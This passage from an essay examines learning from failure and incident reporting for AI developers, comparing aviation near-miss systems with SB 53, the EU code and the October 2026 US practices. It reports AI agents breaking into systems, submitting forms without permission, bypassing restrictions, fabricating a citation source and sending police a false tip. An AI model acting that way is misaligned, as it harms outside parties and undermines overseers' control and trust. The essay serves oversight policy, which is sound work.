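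Later work has cast serious doubt on the method behind many studies of learning from failure. Bennett and Snyder's *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) applied the standard statistical approach to random data in which nobody learned anything, and still found strong evidence of learning from failure. This is partly because the approach can create a mechanical link between past failures and later results.

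Companies can seem to learn from failure even when their successes and failures come in random order. If three companies each launch three rockets, the first might fail only on its first launch, the second only on its second and the third only on its third. Of the six launches up to and including those failures, three fail, or 50%. None of the three later launches fails, but they had to succeed because each company has only one failure in its record. A statistical model that compares each company with its own average can contain a milder version of the same distortion.

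Bennett and Snyder applied improved models to liver transplant data and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. Their paper won the *Strategy Science* Best Paper Award 2026, and the award committee wrote that the flaw in earlier models had shaped the conclusions of "an entire literature". The paper cites the launch study but does not refute it, since transplants and rockets may differ. However, the launch study's figures of 89% and 34% depend on its model having measured learning correctly, so they are not a reliable guide to how long an AI developer will remember an incident.

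In a 2013 study, Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino examined individual learning among 71 heart surgeons, who carried out more than 6,500 procedures with a new technique over ten years. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. The researchers' explanation is that surgeons who blame their own failures on circumstances have no reason to change what they do, but more readily attribute a colleague's failure to a mistake. This study, too, relates results to counts of earlier successes and failures, so some of Bennett and Snyder's doubts may apply to it.

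The surgeons and the launch organisations seem to have reacted differently to their own failures, possibly because a lost rocket leads to a formal inquiry, while a surgeon may review a bad operation alone.

Anthropic's July search fits the pattern among surgeons. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that the search began after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had learned nothing from its own break-in in January, because nobody at the company knew about it. It learned to look from another company's failure, and could do so only because OpenAI had published an account.

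### Why the best record may be a poor model

Learning from others' successes can also mislead because the very highest performers may be less skilled than those just below them. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described this problem in 2012. It can arise when luck has a large effect and early luck leads to more luck, because an extreme result is then a sign that something other than skill was at work. In their experiments, people still tended to regard the top performers as the most skilled.

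Suppose half of all development teams are steady, with yearly results that average 60 points and have a standard deviation of 5. The other half gamble, and their results average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If the results are normally distributed, three-quarters of the teams that score about 65 are steady, but more than 99% of the teams that score about 80 are gamblers. A company that wanted to copy a team's methods would do better to choose one that scored 65 than one that scored 80.

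The most successful competitor is a bad guess for the most skilled when some competitors take much larger risks than others. The top scorer among ten checkpoints on one test is still the best guess, because luck affects all ten equally. But a developer that moves fastest, tests most lightly and has had no known incident may be very good at its work, or it may be the luckiest of several that gambled. Competitors who relax their own tests to keep up will take on the same risk and may not avoid an incident.

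### Learning from a handful of incidents

Anthropic's assessment covered seven harmful runs, far fewer than the 426 failed launches. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz describe how organisations can learn from so few events. Organisations can study each event in more detail and let people with different interests interpret it. They can also treat events that nearly happened, or could have happened, as experience.

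AI developers with good records can follow this advice more literally than most organisations, because restarting a model from a transcript produces runs that could have happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop observed that AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a system may give different outputs under similar conditions. A developer that has kept the weights and the environment can measure this variation by rerunning the model, but a customer or victim usually has neither.

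Studying one event from many sides also has a limit, because ten interpretations of one break-in are still ten hypotheses about the same event.

Some findings about other organisations probably apply to AI developers too. People investigate failures and neglect lucky escapes, as NASA did with Atlantis, and a company can learn from failures it has not experienced itself. The rates at which organisations learn and forget are much less likely to apply. Desai chose space launches partly because failures there are high-profile and hard to conceal, whereas the January break-in stayed hidden for months.

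Models also change much faster than rockets. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic was less concerned about the January incident than about the other three, partly because the model had first tried to give up and partly because many of the behaviours had changed considerably in later generations. The behaviours may well have changed, but a company that discounts old failures on those grounds must also discount old successes.

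### Outside investigators

A company that investigates itself chooses which period to examine and which causes to consider. Outsiders can correct this only if they can look beyond the days of the incident, since the decisions that made it possible often came weeks earlier. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows this, while the METR and Redwood review at OpenAI excluded the company's training and safeguards.

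There is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR, before METR had begun its work. This is only one case, and there are too few investigations of AI companies to measure whether investigating them reduces later incidents.

The October practices recommend using independent external auditors, having people verify key facts, and having models from a different family cross-check those facts. The reviewers at OpenAI had relied on an OpenAI model to read most of their material. A model from another company might have made different mistakes, and comparing the two would have shown which conclusions depended on which model read the material.

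AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate American aviation accidents without needing a company's permission and so does not have to protect its access. US law also bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over the wording.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

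The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, but NASA runs the reporting system. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

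The evidence for the system consists more of examples than of measurements. Reports are voluntary, so their number depends as much on pilots' willingness to write as on how dangerous flying is. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to tell how much the system contributed, because aircraft, training and traffic control have also improved. Desai points out that older airlines, which have more experience of failure, have fewer accidents. This is also weak evidence of learning, because airlines that kept crashing may have gone out of business early.

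An AI version of pilot incident reporting would need two changes. Pilots report their own actions, but an AI agent that has broken a rule may not report itself, so the system would have to protect the employee who noticed and perhaps also the one who let the test continue. The system would also have to do more than remove names to protect identities, because AI companies are few and easy to recognise, and a report about an unusual test may still reveal whose test it was.

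NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates two activities that people in this debate often confuse. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that qualifies under a rule. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, so that everyone can learn. Aviation's system is mostly information sharing, while most legal duties on AI developers concern incident reporting. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans a community in which organisations can exchange lessons, which would be a start on information sharing.

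### Rewards that do not depend on outcomes

A company that rewards people for results rewards some of them for luck. Suppose a safety check lowers the chance that a launch causes harm from 10% to 2%, and managers earn a bonus for three launches in a row without harm. A manager who does the check each time has a 94% chance of the bonus, and one who always skips it still has a 73% chance. If skipping the check also means launching weeks earlier, and the company also pays for speed, many managers will earn more by skipping it.

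The company could instead reward managers for doing the check and recording doubts honestly, whatever happens after the launch. Some experimental evidence supports this. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people who expected to answer for how they made a decision were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. Their laboratory exercise about a product budget was very different from an AI launch, but the temptation to defend an earlier choice is similar.

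Such rewards can encourage box-ticking, since a team can follow every step of a useless procedure. The company still needs outcomes to judge whether the procedure works, but it should look at many of them, and use them to evaluate the procedure more than the person who followed it and had bad luck.

The law can apply the same principle to companies. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest making AI companies liable for failing to follow basic safety rules. That would give a company a reason to isolate its tests properly even when it expects to get away with a careless setup. They also want companies to be held responsible for the harm their agents do, intended or not, so the proposal covers both the process and the result.

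### What the rules require

The October practices cover both "SI control incidents", in which an agent exceeds its limits without instructions to do so, and "control near-misses", which did not become incidents but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI.) The definition of a near-miss doesn't depend on harm or luck, so an agent that tries to escape and fails can count.

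NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to prepare an after-action report and to document the decision to restart and the remaining risk. Reports to the government should explain the unsanctioned actions and describe which systems an agent entered. Developers should also share near misses with NIST and the NSA. All of these practices are voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should give the public details, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

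The agencies' definition of a control incident has a gap, because it excludes cases where an agent misbehaves after somebody plants instructions in a web page. The agencies treat those actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion and objects that the practices are written mainly for the labs. None of the outside organisations that agents affected was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security services to such organisations, but the observation still holds.

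California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. No actual harm is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

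A developer's report under SB 53 must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to explain the cause. The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so it would apparently qualify only if it met the condition about deception.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for the most detail about causes. Signing is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one follows after the incident is resolved. Companies report near misses only as supporting evidence, when a pattern of them seems connected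 to a serious incident. Some misbehaviour fits none of the categories that trigger a report, as The Next Web pointed out about the German wiki.

| Rule | Binding? | Near misses | Analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practices of October 2026 | No | Developers should share them | Developers should explain what happened |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Not in general, though one kind of deception counts without harm | Not required |
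| EU code of practice | For signatories | Only if linked to a serious incident | Required |

No rule in the table requires a developer to report a near miss and analyse its causes when nothing serious followed. If one had required both, somebody outside OpenAI would have seen the warnings there in May and June.

The US government added a narrower demand on 9 October. Officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The notification requirement may not cover near misses, since a near miss may have no affected party.

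### The companies' own procedures

OpenAI's voluntary framework covers some of what the law leaves out. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, whether or not it harmed anyone. Any employee can flag a case. Investigators then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

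| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | None fixed |

These targets are a large change, since one of the six cases OpenAI published with the framework dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. In that case, a model that could not find a source to cite uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI intends to disclose cases even before it has finished investigating them. Early disclosure should help other developers check for the same behaviour without waiting for a full explanation. But early explanations will sometimes be wrong, as Anthropic's was in July, so OpenAI will need to correct them as prominently as it published them.

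The most serious cases have the least definite timetable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Complex cases take longer, but the company could set a deadline for a short first notice without setting one for the full report.

OpenAI still decides what to publish. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. If it published how many cases employees flagged and how many it rejected, outsiders could see how selective it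 was.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable timetable. So far, it has released detailed reports on groups of incidents. On 9 October, it disclosed four types of unintended behaviour, including submitting forms without permission and bypassing restrictions to reach certain public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved, and restricted some of its models' internet access in the testing phase of training.

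The tip arrived on 18 July and went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September, according to TechRadar. Anthropic therefore published roughly nine business days after the discovery, which would have met OpenAI's target for a minor investigation. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. OpenAI's target and the 15-day deadline in SB 53 both start at discovery, so neither limits how long an incident can go undetected.

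### When reporting rewards concealment

Reporting duties can make careful companies look bad. Suppose one developer has ten incidents, finds nine and reports all nine, while another has 30, finds six and reports all six. Neither has hidden anything, but anyone who compares the totals will think the second developer is safer, and it has saved money on monitoring. If customers, journalists or courts punish companies for the number of incidents they report, the cheapest way for a company to lower its total is to stop looking for incidents.

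Companies can also save money by deliberately hiding incidents. A company that reports an incident bears some cost in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, but one that hides it pays only if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, reporting is cheaper on average only when being caught would cost more than ten times as much. Regulators can raise the penalty for hiding incidents, improve the chance of finding them, or reduce the cost of reporting, as aviation did with near misses.

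AI developers may face growing legal risks from being candid about incidents. California's lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI told the attorney general's office about losing control of its agents. In the SC Media article, the lawyer and security entrepreneur Ilia Kolochenko warns that prosecutors may have to act once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint. In the National Law Review, a practising lawyer notes that the October practices do not mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. This advice is sensible for a client, but following it could keep the analysis of causes from other developers who need it.

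Aviation's limits on immunity are a better starting point than immunity for everything, which would let a company injure somebody through carelessness and escape the consequences by filing a report. A developer that promptly reports a near miss could be protected from penalties for that report, but not for actual harm, deliberate violations or failing to fix what it found. Victims would keep their right to sue.

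This protection would matter most for near misses inside a developer's own network, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn of them.
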